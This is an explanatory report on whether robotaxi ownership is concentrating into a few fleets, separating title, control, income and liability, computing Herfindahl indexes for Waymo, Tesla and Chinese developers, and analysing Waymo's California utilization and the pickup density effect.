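# Does Self-Driving Capital Concentrate Ownership in a Few Large Fleets?

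## What would it mean for ownership of self-driving machines to concentrate?

Autonomous capital is equipment that does work that once needed a human operator. Examples include driverless cars, trucks and tractors. The operator of the older machines was often also the owner. Households drive their own cars, many ride-hailing drivers use their own cars for work, and some truckers own their trucks. A self-driving machine does not need its owner to drive it, so a pension fund, a car-rental company or an individual investor can own it as easily as the person who rides in it. Some people in the industry expect ownership to pass to a few large fleets. Others expect it to stay spread out, and the two groups do not always mean the same thing by "ownership" or "concentrate."

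### The car and the parties around it

Engineers grade driving automation on the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must stay ready to take over when it signals. At Level 4 it does all the driving and, if something fails, brings itself to a safe stop without help, but only under set conditions, usually inside an area the company has mapped in advance. Level 5 would drop those limits. The level describes the feature in use, so the same car may run at Level 4 downtown and at Level 2, with a human driver in charge, on a country road.

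A robotaxi is a car that sells rides to the public without a human driver. Today's robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves only within a mapped area. A human driver can follow demand wherever it appears, but a robotaxi cannot leave its area however much a rider would pay. Grace Truslow and Rebecca Higgins make this point in a Lyft-funded paper on mixed human and driverless ride services for the Eno Center for Transportation.

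Several companies may be involved in building and running one self-driving car. One example is the robotaxi version of the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV. As Nuro describes the program, Lucid builds the car and installs the self-driving hardware on its production line in Arizona. Nuro supplies the driving system, which consists of software, sensors, computers and remote support, and Uber licenses it. The three companies plan 20,000 or more cars, which Uber and outside fleet partners will own and operate. Riders will be able to book them only in Uber's app. Hertz (2026) announced that its affiliate Oro Mobility would charge, clean and repair the cars and staff their depots. According to Moon's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026), the partners began tests in San Francisco in November 2026 with nobody at the wheel. They expect to open the service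 to the public in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

The roles in this example recur across the industry. The title holder legally owns the vehicles. The fleet operator runs them day to day, whether or not it holds title to them. The dispatch platform is the app that matches riders with vehicles and sets fares. Uber does this for more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners, according to Singh's *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*. The lender provides debt financing. For example, the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led a $5 billion loan to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, in October 2026, according to Dina's *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (2026).

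One company can also fill most of these roles. Waymo makes its own driving system, and in San Francisco it sells rides in its own cars through its own app. Truslow and Higgins note that many states drafted their first laws on driverless cars with this kind of company in mind, although partnerships like the one behind the Lucid car are becoming common.

### Four parts of ownership

The owner of a family car holds four things at once, and seldom has reason to tell them apart:

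- Title is legal ownership, the name on the registration.
- Residual control is the right to decide how the car is used wherever no contract or law has settled it. One line of economic theory treats this right as the core of ownership.
- Residual income is what is left of the car's earnings after everyone with a fixed claim has been paid.
- Liability is the duty to pay when the car hurts someone or damages something.

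Contracts can assign title, residual income, liability and residual control to different parties. Suppose an investment fund buys one of the Lucid cars and rents it to a fleet company for a fixed daily sum. The fund holds title. The fleet company pays for charging, cleaning, repairs and a license for the driving system, and keeps whatever remains, which is the residual income. The maker of the driving system has agreed to cover crashes, so it carries the liability. The dispatch platform has residual control because the contracts let it decide any matter they don't cover. For example, if the power fails across the city, as it has in San Francisco, and the contracts don't cover whether the cars should keep running, the platform decides.

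These parties are in very different financial positions. Uber keeps about 20 percent of what customers pay across its services, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in Semafor's *Uber's $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world* (2026). The other figures below are invented.

| One car, one day | Busy day | Slow day |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | $300 | $240 |
| Platform's commission (20%) | $60 | $48 |
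| License for the driving system | $50 | $50 |
| Rent to the fund | $70 | $70 |
| Charging, cleaning, repairs | $70 | $70 |
| Left for the fleet company | $50 | $2 |

If fares fall by a fifth, the fleet company loses nearly everything it would have made, while the fund still collects $70. Yet of the four, only the fund would appear in a search of vehicle registrations. If the fund had borrowed to buy the car, there would also be a lender with a fixed claim on the fund and, if the car secured the loan, a right to take the car if payments stopped.

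So a forecast about "who will own the robotaxis" is incomplete until the forecaster picks one of the four. Thousands of small investors could hold title while one platform made most of the decisions. Or a single finance company could hold title to every car in a city and have no more control over them than a bank has over a mortgaged house.

### Three claims that often run together

People who predict concentration may have any of three changes in mind. Each could happen without the others.

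Ownership may move **from users to non-users**. A user is whoever drives the machine or would have driven it, such as a commuter in a private car or a ride-hailing driver who supplies both labor and vehicle. *The end of the driver's license* (Fore, 2026) reports a prediction by Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, that in 15 or 20 years "nobody's going to own a car." Macdonald has an interest in the outcome, since people without cars buy rides. His main reason was that a private car sits idle 98 percent of the day, which is, if anything, slightly too high. *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) cites an average of 58.6 minutes a day that Americans spend traveling by vehicle, and a car that carried one person on all those trips would be idle for about 96 percent of the day. Idleness is a reason to expect the change, but evidence that it is under way would have to come from how many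 households still keep a car and what share of their trips they make in it.

Ownership may move from persons to firms. When Hertz announced Oro, it described an industry moving from personally owned vehicles to commercial fleets, though Hertz has a stake in this shift because it sells services to such fleets. The shift does not depend on driverless cars, since, according to the announcement, Oro also runs ordinary cars on Uber's platform with drivers it employs. Vehicle registrations sorted by type of owner would be the natural evidence for the shift, but they would count a small saver who sets up a company to hold two robotaxis as a firm.

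Ownership may move **from many firms to few**. This is what economists usually mean by concentration, and measuring it requires another kind of data, which is each firm's market share over several years.

In Li and Zardini's model of sharing private self-driving cars, the first change can happen without the other two. Residents may own a city's shared fleet, and some of them buy a car only to hire it out. These investors don't use their cars, but they are individuals rather than firms, and there may be a great many of them. In Khosrowshahi's forecast, the second change happens without the third, at least in the suburbs. He told Semafor that he expects big financial institutions, "the Blackstones of the world," to own the fleets in major markets, and entrepreneurs with a garage or two to own them in the suburbs. Firms would replace individual owners, but the suburbs would still have many firms.

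### Measuring concentration

The usual yardstick for the change from many firms to few is the Herfindahl index. It is the sum of the squared percentage market shares. If three companies supply 60, 30 and 10 percent of the robotaxi rides in a city, the index is

60² + 30² + 10² = 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader, with 60 percent of the rides, accounts for 78 percent of the index. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and is close to zero when the market is split among many tiny firms. American competition authorities generally treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). They presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market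 is likely to increase market power. If the two smaller companies in the example merged, the index would rise by 600, to 5,200.

These thresholds are strict for an industry with few entrants. When firms are the same size, the index is 10,000 divided by the number of firms. A city with five equal robotaxi companies would therefore score 2,000, the lowest score possible with five firms, and still count as highly concentrated.

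The choice of market is one of two choices that can change a concentration index far more than any merger. In June 2025 Waymo provided about 20.5 percent of ride-hailing trips within its San Francisco service area, according to Truslow and Higgins. That share added about 420 points to the index for all ride-hailing companies there. If Waymo had been the only company selling driverless rides, the index for driverless rides alone would have been 10,000.

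The other choice is whether to measure concentration among owners, operators or dispatchers. For example, a city's 1,000 robotaxis might belong to 100 investors with ten cars each, while four fleet operators run 250 cars apiece and one app dispatches every ride. The index would be 100 for owners, 2,500 for operators and 10,000 for dispatchers. All three figures are correct, but someone who reported only one could describe the city as unconcentrated or as a monopoly, depending on which they chose.

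The other two changes also barely move the index. If a million households with one car each sold their cars to 1,000 leasing companies of equal size, every car would pass from a person to a firm, but the index would rise only from 0.01 to 10, out of a maximum of 10,000.

### The case for concentration and the case against

Those who expect a few large fleets start from costs. A robotaxi company must map each city, set up depots and staff its remote support before it sells a ride there. Much of that spending stays the same however many trips it sells, so the average cost of a trip falls as the number of trips rises. The cars also carry expensive sensors and computers. Truslow and Higgins reason that to pay for them, a company has to keep each car running as close to around the clock as it can, which a household cannot do. Khosrowshahi points out that today's ride-hailing drivers also buy,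 insure, charge, repair and position their cars. Without drivers, someone else must do this work, and a depot can do most of it for hundreds of cars at once. A larger fleet may also have an idle car nearer to each rider, which could help it grow larger still. And large companies can borrow more than small ones can. Dimauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo plans to use part of its new loan to grow from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027.

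Those who expect ownership to stay spread out point to peaks in demand. A company that buys enough robotaxis for a rainy Friday evening will have many of them parked on Tuesday morning. Human drivers with their own cars can cover the peaks, since they come out when fares rise and do something else when fares drop. Truslow and Higgins therefore expect drivers and robotaxis to share the market for a long time. Households have reasons to keep a car too. They can leave child seats and equipment in it, use it whenever they want, and take it beyond the areas robotaxi services have mapped. Owning also tends to be cheaper than paying by the ride above roughly 6,000 miles a year. If self-driving cars go on sale to the public, owners could hire them out through a platform during idle hours, which Tesla has said it aims to allow on its robotaxi network. Small owners might not need scale of their own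 if they could license a driving system, use a contractor's depot and find riders through a platform. Shared services can succeed without displacing private owners. Truslow and Higgins note that people have kept buying bicycles as bike-share schemes have spread through many cities.

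## Who owns the robotaxis now in service?

Most of the cars that robotaxis might replace belong to households. More than nine in ten American households have at least one vehicle, and the country has more than 250 million cars and light trucks. It has fewer than 7,000 robotaxis, or fewer than three for every 100,000 ordinary vehicles.

Taxis had mixed ownership before automation. New York City capped its yellow cabs at about 13,600 by requiring each to carry a transferable permit called a medallion. Individuals held some medallions and companies held the rest, and many drivers rented a cab by the shift. Ride-hailing moved ownership toward drivers. Uber and Lyft built their American business on cars that drivers owned, leased or rented, but the two apps took nearly all the bookings. The Herfindahl index of concentration for human-driven ride-hailing was therefore close to zero when measured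 by car ownership and at least about 5,000 when measured by each app's share of bookings.

A robotaxi has no driver to bring the car, so some company has to supply it.

### Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

Waymo has the largest American fleet, with 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). At the start of September, *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reproduced a Bloomberg breakdown by city, with more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, together about two thirds of the fleet. Austin had more than 300, Atlanta and Miami more than 200 each, and eight other cities about 100 or fewer each. By late October Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and preparing to enter about a dozen more cities and ten other countries.

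Waymo would have to add about 1,100 vehicles a month to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, the goal Dimauro reported. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, mentions a reported interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo looks likely to miss that goal, since a fleet tracker whose news feed runs to early December still lists only 4,523 vehicles.

Waymo buys its vehicles from carmakers. In November, its Texas fleet had 874 Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 Ojai vans built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr.

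Tesla builds the car, writes the driving software, runs the service and takes the bookings itself. Its newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, is a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, every Cybercab built in October went into Tesla's own fleet. The company has since invited a few selected customers to buy one.

Texas has the best public record of how quickly these fleets are growing. Since May 28, 2026, companies that carry passengers or goods there without a human driver have needed state authorization and must list their vehicles under it. Quartz (2026) reported the first counts: 577 vehicles for Waymo, 317 for the developer Avride, 47 for Nuro, 42 for Tesla and 35 for Zoox. On September 1, Waymo had 736 and Tesla had 314, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*. On November 17, Tesla moved ahead with 1,507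 to Waymo's 1,321, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

A car on the list may not be carrying riders, since companies add and delete their own vehicles, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs on the list by November 26, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. The gap was far wider in September, when Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, found only eight Tesla robotaxis active in Austin over a week. Tesla's robotaxis have also driven much less than Waymo's. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, while Waymo's have driven more than 200 million, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous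 Miles*.

Texas does not require authorization for people who use their own self-driving car for personal trips, so their cars would not appear on the state's list. Even if households bought many such cars, the list would still consist entirely of companies.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, is much smaller. It designs its own vehicle, runs the fleet and has its own booking app. Its fleet is about 124 vehicles, just over half of them in Nevada. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* lists Zoox as one of three companies with a deployed service there, alongside Tesla and Waymo.

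### The companies behind the depots

Waymo has handed much of the daily work in its newer cities to other firms. It announced in 2024 that Moove, a vehicle-finance company, would run its depots in Phoenix and later Miami. In 2025 it chose the car-rental group Avis Budget for Dallas and Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive for Nashville. In Austin and Atlanta, riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, and Uber's contractor Avomo charges, cleans and repairs them.

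Avomo has a similar job in Spain, where WeRide, a Chinese developer, plans to open a service in Madrid by the end of 2026. According to *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026), WeRide supplies the driving system, Uber supplies the riders, and Avomo runs the local fleet.

These contracts spread the work among more companies but don't necessarily spread ownership. The car-rental companies would become owners only if they bought the vehicles themselves, as Uber's fleet partners plan to do with the Lucid cars.

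### Chinese developers and the partners who buy their cars

Chinese developers have gone further than Waymo or Tesla in letting someone else own the car, especially abroad.

Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, 2026, and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its results filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It developed the current models with Toyota and the Chinese carmakers BAIC and GAC. Pony AI runs a fleet itself and also sells robotaxis to partners, who put them into service and pay a license fee for its technology over the life of each car, according to 杨 (2026), *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. Riders in Guangzhou can book through Pony AI's own app. In Zagreb, where Pony AI has worked with partners since April, riders book through the Uber app or the app of a company named Verne.

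Pony AI's product revenue grew 124.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026, while its services revenue grew 66 percent. 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) attributes the rise in product revenue mainly to deliveries of complete cars to partner fleets. According to the same article, the growth depends on those partners ordering more. The size of future orders is also uncertain. 杨 reports that Uber and other partners have committed to deploy more than 4,000 vehicles, but Pony AI's filing describes more than 4,000 overseas vehicles as still under negotiation.

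WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis on October 31, about 600 of them in the Middle East, according to WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Outside China, local partners invest in the fleet and WeRide supplies the technology and remote support, leaving the rest of the operating work to the partners. WeRide presents this as a way to expand with less capital. More than 90 percent of its robotaxi revenue in the third quarter came from abroad, although the Middle Eastern cars were about a quarter of its fleet.

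Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. It doubled its fleet in Dubai and is testing in London with Uber and Lyft. Gasgoo reports that it works with a local company, AutoGo, in Abu Dhabi. The city and distance figures don't show Baidu's share of the world's robotaxis or how many of its cars belong to partners.

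The table sets out the main arrangements. "Depots" covers charging, cleaning and repairs.

| Fleet | Title | Driving system | Depots | Booking app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo and contractors | Waymo |
| Waymo, Austin and Atlanta | Waymo | Waymo | Avomo | Uber |
| Waymo, Dallas | Waymo | Waymo | Avis Budget | Waymo |
| Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla |
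| Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Zoox |
| Lucid cars (from 2027) | Uber and fleet partners | Nuro | Oro Mobility | Uber |
| Pony AI, own fleet | Pony AI | Pony AI | Pony AI | Pony AI |
| Pony AI, partner fleets | Partners | Pony AI | Partners | Uber and Verne in Zagreb |
| WeRide, Madrid (planned) | Local partners | WeRide | Avomo | Uber |
| Baidu, mainland China | Unclear | Baidu | Baidu | Baidu |

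No outside investor appears in the column for the driving system. When a developer brings in a partner, the partner takes over ownership of the vehicles, the depot or the bookings, and the developer keeps the software.

### Three indexes for the same cars

Only the United States has a usable count for every operator. Platform Aeronaut's *United States* tracker lists 6,669 vehicles. Waymo has 4,523, Tesla 1,426, Avride 344, Zoox 124, Hyundai's subsidiary Motional 109 and Nuro 100, and five other companies have 43 between them. The count is a little behind the Texas list for both Waymo and Tesla, and it includes cars still in testing, such as Nuro's.

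**Driving system.** Nearly all of these companies run their own driving system, so each one's share of the cars is also its share of the driving systems. Waymo has 67.8 percent, Tesla 21.4 percent and Avride 5.2 percent, and nobody else has as much as 2 percent. The index is

67.8² + 21.4² + 5.2² + the rest ≈ 4,600 + 457 + 27 + 8 = 5,092.

Waymo and Tesla hold title to the robotaxis they run. Ownership of the other 720 is harder to establish but hardly affects the index for title, which would be 5,057 if each had a different owner and 5,173 if a single company owned them all.

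**App.** Uber takes the bookings for Waymo's roughly 500 cars in Austin and Atlanta. Counting them as Uber's cuts Waymo's share to 60.3 percent. The index also depends on how riders book the 596 cars that do not belong to Waymo, Tesla or Zoox. It would be 4,188 if every operator used its own app and 4,370 if all 596 cars were on Uber. Nashville's cars are still counted as Waymo's, though Lyft is a partner there.

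All three results are more than twice the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market. The main change from human-driven ride-hailing is in title to the cars, which has gone from almost no concentration to more than 5,000 points. The apps are somewhat less concentrated than when Uber and Lyft had nearly all the bookings, because Waymo and Tesla have added their own.

Legal ownership of the cars could spread out again without any change in who supplies the driving software. Suppose Waymo sold its American cars to 100 partners of equal size, on the terms Pony AI offers abroad, and kept supplying the driving system. The concentration index for legal ownership would fall from about 5,090 to about 540, which counts as unconcentrated, while the index for driving systems would stay at 5,092.

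Counting cars probably understates Waymo's lead, because its cars drive more miles. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October Waymo was covering seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally. For those two companies alone, the index is 6,355 by number of cars and 7,812 by miles.

### Why the national figure misleads

Nobody in Phoenix can hail a robotaxi in Las Vegas. Riders choose among the companies in their own city, and the national index mixes together cities where one company is alone with cities where several compete. The tracker's counts by state are a rough substitute for city data:

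| State | Robotaxis | Largest operator | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 723 | Waymo, 100% | 10,000 |
| California | 2,161 | Waymo, 88% | 7,844 |
| Texas | 2,921 | Waymo, 43% | 3,813 |
| Nevada | 234 | Motional, 47% | 3,599 |

The average index across the nine states with robotaxis, weighted by fleet size, is about 6,290. That is about 1,200 points above the national figure, so the national index understates the concentration that riders of a typical robotaxi face.

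National and state concentration can also move in opposite directions. Waymo's 60 cars in Nevada lower the state's index to 3,599, from the 5,320 it would be with only Motional and Zoox. The same cars raise the national index from 5,061 to 5,092 because they add to the fleet of the company that is already largest. As Waymo enters cities where others already operate, measured national concentration would rise even though riders in those cities would have more companies to choose from.

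Even state figures are too broad to show how much choice riders have. Tesla's robotaxis operate in five Texas cities, and the state's list does not give the city where each car will run. Someone in a suburb that only one company serves has no choice, whatever the index for Texas. Shares within a city can also change quickly. Lambert reported that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did for one week in October, a month after he had counted eight Tesla robotaxis there. The Texas index would have missed most of that kind of change. Among the companies on the list, it fell only from about 4,230 in late May to about 3,930 in mid-November, while Tesla's share rose from 4 percent to 46 percent and Waymo lost first place.

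## Does a larger fleet keep its vehicles busier?

Waymo may lead because it started early, or because size is an advantage in itself. If a large fleet can keep each car busier than a small one can, it spreads the price of the car over more rides, and small fleets will struggle no matter when they enter the market. The two usual measures of utilization are rides per vehicle per day and the occupied-mile share, which is the fraction of a car's miles driven with a passenger aboard.

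California is the best place to check, because the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires robotaxi operators to report their rides and miles every quarter. Waymo claims confidentiality for parts of its reports, according to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, but its monthly totals are public.

### Nearly half the miles carry nobody

The filings separately report miles driven with no ride assigned, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, and those for the second quarter come from monthly totals compiled by Platform Aeronaut. Hubbard does not give the third-quarter pickup miles, but they follow by subtraction.

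| Waymo in California | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles with no ride assigned | 7.4 million | 11.1 million |
| Miles driven to pickups | 4.2 million | 4.9 million |
| Miles with a passenger | 16.6 million | 17.3 million |
| All miles | 28.1 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles without a rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |

Waymo's rides fell 3 percent while its miles rose 18 percent, and more than 70 percent of the extra miles had no ride assigned. Waymo drove about 3.9 empty miles per ride, up from 2.7 the quarter before and more than in any month from December 2023 to June 2026. Those empty miles still cost money. Remote staff helped stopped cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so calls for help rose with mileage even though rides fell.

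The longer record gives more support to the idea that growth keeps vehicles busier. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, followed Waymo's California service from its commercial launch in August 2023 through December 2025, over 86 million miles and nearly 14 million rides. The occupied-mile share was 36 percent in the first month and settled at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. It reached 59 percent in the spring of 2026 before falling to 52 percent that summer.

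Waiting times followed a similar pattern. Vehicles waited an average of 37 minutes between passengers in December 2023, 18 minutes in May 2025 and 17 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, based on dividing the waiting hours in the filings by the number of rides. Between May 2025 and spring 2026, the wait barely changed while monthly rides grew by more than half.

### Rides per vehicle per day

Waymo doesn't publish the size of its California fleet, so rides per vehicle have to be estimated. Its cars completed 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. Bloomberg's city counts, which Herger reproduced, total at least 2,100 cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles on September 1, plus a few dozen in San Diego. Assuming 2,100 cars, each averaged about 24 rides a day in September and about 21 a day over the whole quarter.

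September's figure is 24 rides per car per day, give or take three. Bloomberg's fleet counts are minimums, and a true fleet of 2,400 would lower the figure to 21. By the state counts given earlier, Waymo has 88 percent of California's 2,161 robotaxis, or about 1,900 cars, which would raise it to 27. Every count also includes cars that were in the depot or not yet carrying the public, so a car in active service gave somewhat more rides. Herger's estimate of 1.4 million rides a month in the Bay Area alone, or nearly 40 per car per day, seems too high, since the whole state averaged under 1.3 million a month in July and August.

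Waymo's rides per car do not seem to have changed much since its fleet passed about 1,500 vehicles, though the estimates are imprecise. In May 2025, Waymo averaged about 24 rides per car per day nationally. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) gives more than 1,500 vehicles, and Hall's *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (2026) gives more than 250,000 rides a week. At the end of August 2025, Waymo had about 800 cars in San Francisco and 500 in Los Angeles, according to Truslow and Higgins, and its California rides that September work out to 26 per car per day. A year later, it had roughly 60 percent more cars and 50 percent more rides.

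Comparing cities is even less favorable to large fleets. Truslow and Higgins collected estimates of Waymo's daily rides in four cities in June 2025. Dividing these by the fleet sizes they report gives about 36 daily rides per car in Austin, which had around 100 cars, and 23 in Phoenix, which had 400. The figures for San Francisco and Los Angeles are 18 and 17, but these are too low because the fleet counts date from August and Waymo was adding cars. Still, the smallest fleet had the most rides per car. It was also the only one of the four on Uber's app, which gave it access to a very large pool of riders.

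| Vehicles | Period | Rides per vehicle per day |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Austin | Mid-2025 | 36 |
| Waymo, California | September 2026 | 24 |
| Waymo, Phoenix | Mid-2025 | 23 |
| Pony AI's newest model, Guangzhou | November 2025 | 23 |
| Lyft drivers, California | 2019–20 | 17 |
| Uber drivers, California | 2019–20 | 15 |
| New York taxis | Planners' assumption, 2023 | 12 |

The Chinese figure, from Pandaily's *Pony.ai Q3 2025* (2025), is a two-week average for one model in one city, so it may overstate how busy the company's whole fleet is. According to Hall, the New York figure is an assumption the city's transit authority used to set its congestion toll. The authority assumed only six trips for a ride-hail car, and both numbers probably leave out trips entirely outside the toll zone. The Uber and Lyft averages include the first months of the pandemic.

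Robotaxis do more rides a day than human-driven cars mainly because they work longer hours. Truslow and Higgins report that the Uber and Lyft drivers in the table worked four to five hours a day, so they did more than three rides an hour. Waymo's 24 rides average one an hour over the full day. Human drivers can choose to work only during busy hours.

Private cars are far less busy than Waymo's. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year in more than 250 million cars and light trucks, or at most 36 miles a day for each. A Waymo car in California covered about 170 miles a day in the third quarter, 90 of them with a passenger. But a private car almost never drives with nobody in it. For human-driven ride-hailing, estimates cited by Truslow and Higgins put the share of miles driven without a passenger between 20 percent and more than 40 percent, which is lower than for taxis. Waymo's share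 was 41 percent in the spring, at the top of that range, and rose above the range in the third quarter.

### Why more cars shorten the trip to the rider

There is a sound theoretical reason, called the density effect, to expect large fleets to do better. When a rider asks for a car, the nearest idle one drives over empty, and that trip is shorter when there are more idle cars in the same area.

Suppose a company has *n* idle cars per square kilometer, scattered at random. A circle of radius *r* around the rider has an area of πr² and contains πnr² idle cars on average. With random scattering, the probability that it contains none is e^(−πnr²), which is also the probability that the nearest car is farther away than *r*. The average distance to the nearest car is the sum of these probabilities over every possible distance:

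∫₀^∞ e^(−πnr²) dr = 1 / (2√n)

With one idle car per square kilometer, the nearest is on average 0.5 km away in a straight line. With four it is 0.25 km away, and with 16 it is 0.125 km away, so halving the distance takes four times as many idle cars. At 20 km an hour, going from one car to four saves 45 seconds. Going from four to 16 saves only 22 seconds and takes four times as many additional cars. On a grid of streets the drive is about a quarter longer, but the pattern is the same.

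Besides shortening pickups, more riders could let a company keep a smaller share of its cars idle. Suppose it wants pickups to average 0.25 km, which requires four idle cars per square kilometer regardless of demand. If demand keeps eight cars busy in each square kilometer, it needs 12 cars there, and 67 percent of them are busy. If demand doubles, it needs 20 cars, and 80 percent are busy. If demand doubles again, it needs 36, and 89 percent are busy. Here too, each doubling raises the busy share by less than the one before.

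The gain depends on adding the cars and riders within the same area. A company that doubles its fleet, riders and territory together still has 67 percent of its cars busy. Waymo has been growing both within its existing territory and into new territory. Its Bay Area territory grew from about 260 square miles in April, according to Electrek (2026), to more than 330 by September, while its Los Angeles territory stayed at around 120.

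The distance Waymo's cars drove to each pickup fits this account. It fell from about 1.1 miles per ride in December 2023 to 0.76 in early 2025, according to the filings, as rides grew more than sevenfold. It then rose to 1.0 mile in the second quarter of 2026 and about 1.2 in the third. Abdelhalim attributes the early decline to a larger fleet and more riders, and thinks expansion into lower-density suburbs helps explain why rides have become longer. That expansion would also put cars farther from the next rider.

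Even a large density effect would leave most of Waymo's empty miles, because driving to pickups accounted for only about 15 percent of its total miles in the second quarter. Halving those pickup miles would have required four times as many idle cars in the same area, and would have raised the share of miles driven with a passenger from 59 percent to about 64 percent.

The density effect can still protect a leader from a small rival. On September 1, Waymo had about 1.4 cars per square kilometer in the Bay Area, including busy ones, so adding cars would still shorten its pickup trips quickly. If Waymo had one idle car per square kilometer and an entrant had a tenth as many, the entrant's pickup trips would be about 1.6 km long, compared with 0.5 km for Waymo. With a quarter of Waymo's idle cars, the entrant's trips would be twice as long as Waymo's, a difference that could be a few hundred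 meters in a crowded downtown. The density effect therefore favors companies that are big in a particular city, but it weakens as the city fills up with cars, which makes it a better argument for a few large services per city than for one.

### The advantage belongs to the dispatcher

The formula depends on how many idle cars the company that assigns the rides can choose from, not on who owns them. In the earlier example, 100 investors own 1,000 robotaxis that get their bookings from one app. A rider is as close to the nearest car as if one company owned them all. If one investment fund owned the same cars but divided them between two apps, pickups would get longer.

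Suppose a city has four idle cars per square kilometer, split equally between two apps. The nearest car is on average 0.35 km from a rider who checks only one app, and 0.25 km from a rider who checks both. Hall notes that ride-hail drivers usually work for more than one app and that riders can switch easily. A driver who has both Uber and Lyft open adds to the idle cars of both companies, so two competing apps can have many of the same cars available.

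Robotaxis could lose this sharing. Waymo in San Francisco and Tesla everywhere use only their own apps, so each must build density with its own vehicles, which favors whichever company can afford the most cars in the city. A platform that takes bookings for several fleets, as Uber wants to, could pool their idle cars and give a small fleet the density of a large one. Austin's 100 busy cars are some evidence that this works, but they are weak evidence about the density effect itself, because a small fleet on a popular app would be busy even if its cars took a long time to reach riders.

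The density effect is therefore a reason to expect concentration among dispatch platforms. It concentrates vehicle ownership only where each platform insists on using its own cars.

### Why empty miles rose while the fleet grew

Hubbard offers three possible reasons for the summer's jump in empty miles, but says the data aren't enough to tell which is right. The fleet may have grown ahead of demand, Waymo may have been positioning cars for expansion, or the service may still have been recovering from a pause in freeway driving that lasted more than two months.

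The freeway pause is the least convincing explanation for the rise in miles driven with no ride assigned. Waymo kept its cars off freeways throughout June, yet they drove about 1.8 such miles per ride that month, the same as in May and hardly more than in April. The figure was 2.7 in the third quarter, when freeway service partly returned. Hubbard suggests that the partial return left cars badly spread out, which is possible, but partial service would then have to be less efficient than no freeway service at all.

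Surplus cars explain more of the rise in miles driven with no ride assigned. Rides in July and August ran about 9 percent below June's weekly rate while Waymo was adding vehicles. About 300 of Waymo's new Ojai vans were in commercial service in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). But those miles rose by half in one quarter, while the California fleet took a year to grow by about 60 percent. Unless nearly all of that growth came in the summer, each car must also have driven more miles with no ride assigned.

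Expansion fits the timing best. In January, Waymo asked for permission to serve more of Northern and Southern California (CPUC 2026), and it got permission in mid-August. It opened in San Diego on September 1. In late October, it announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles in five metropolitan areas, three of them in California (Lambert 2026). The third-quarter filing lists 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796, although Hubbard cautions that this shows where Waymo may operate, not where it sold rides.

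Waymo's occupied-mile share has fallen and recovered before. Truslow and Higgins date its Los Angeles deployment to November 2024. That month, its California miles with no ride assigned rose 39 percent, while rides rose 11 percent. The occupied-mile share fell from 53 percent in October to 47 percent in January, returned to 53 percent in March, and then rose above that level.

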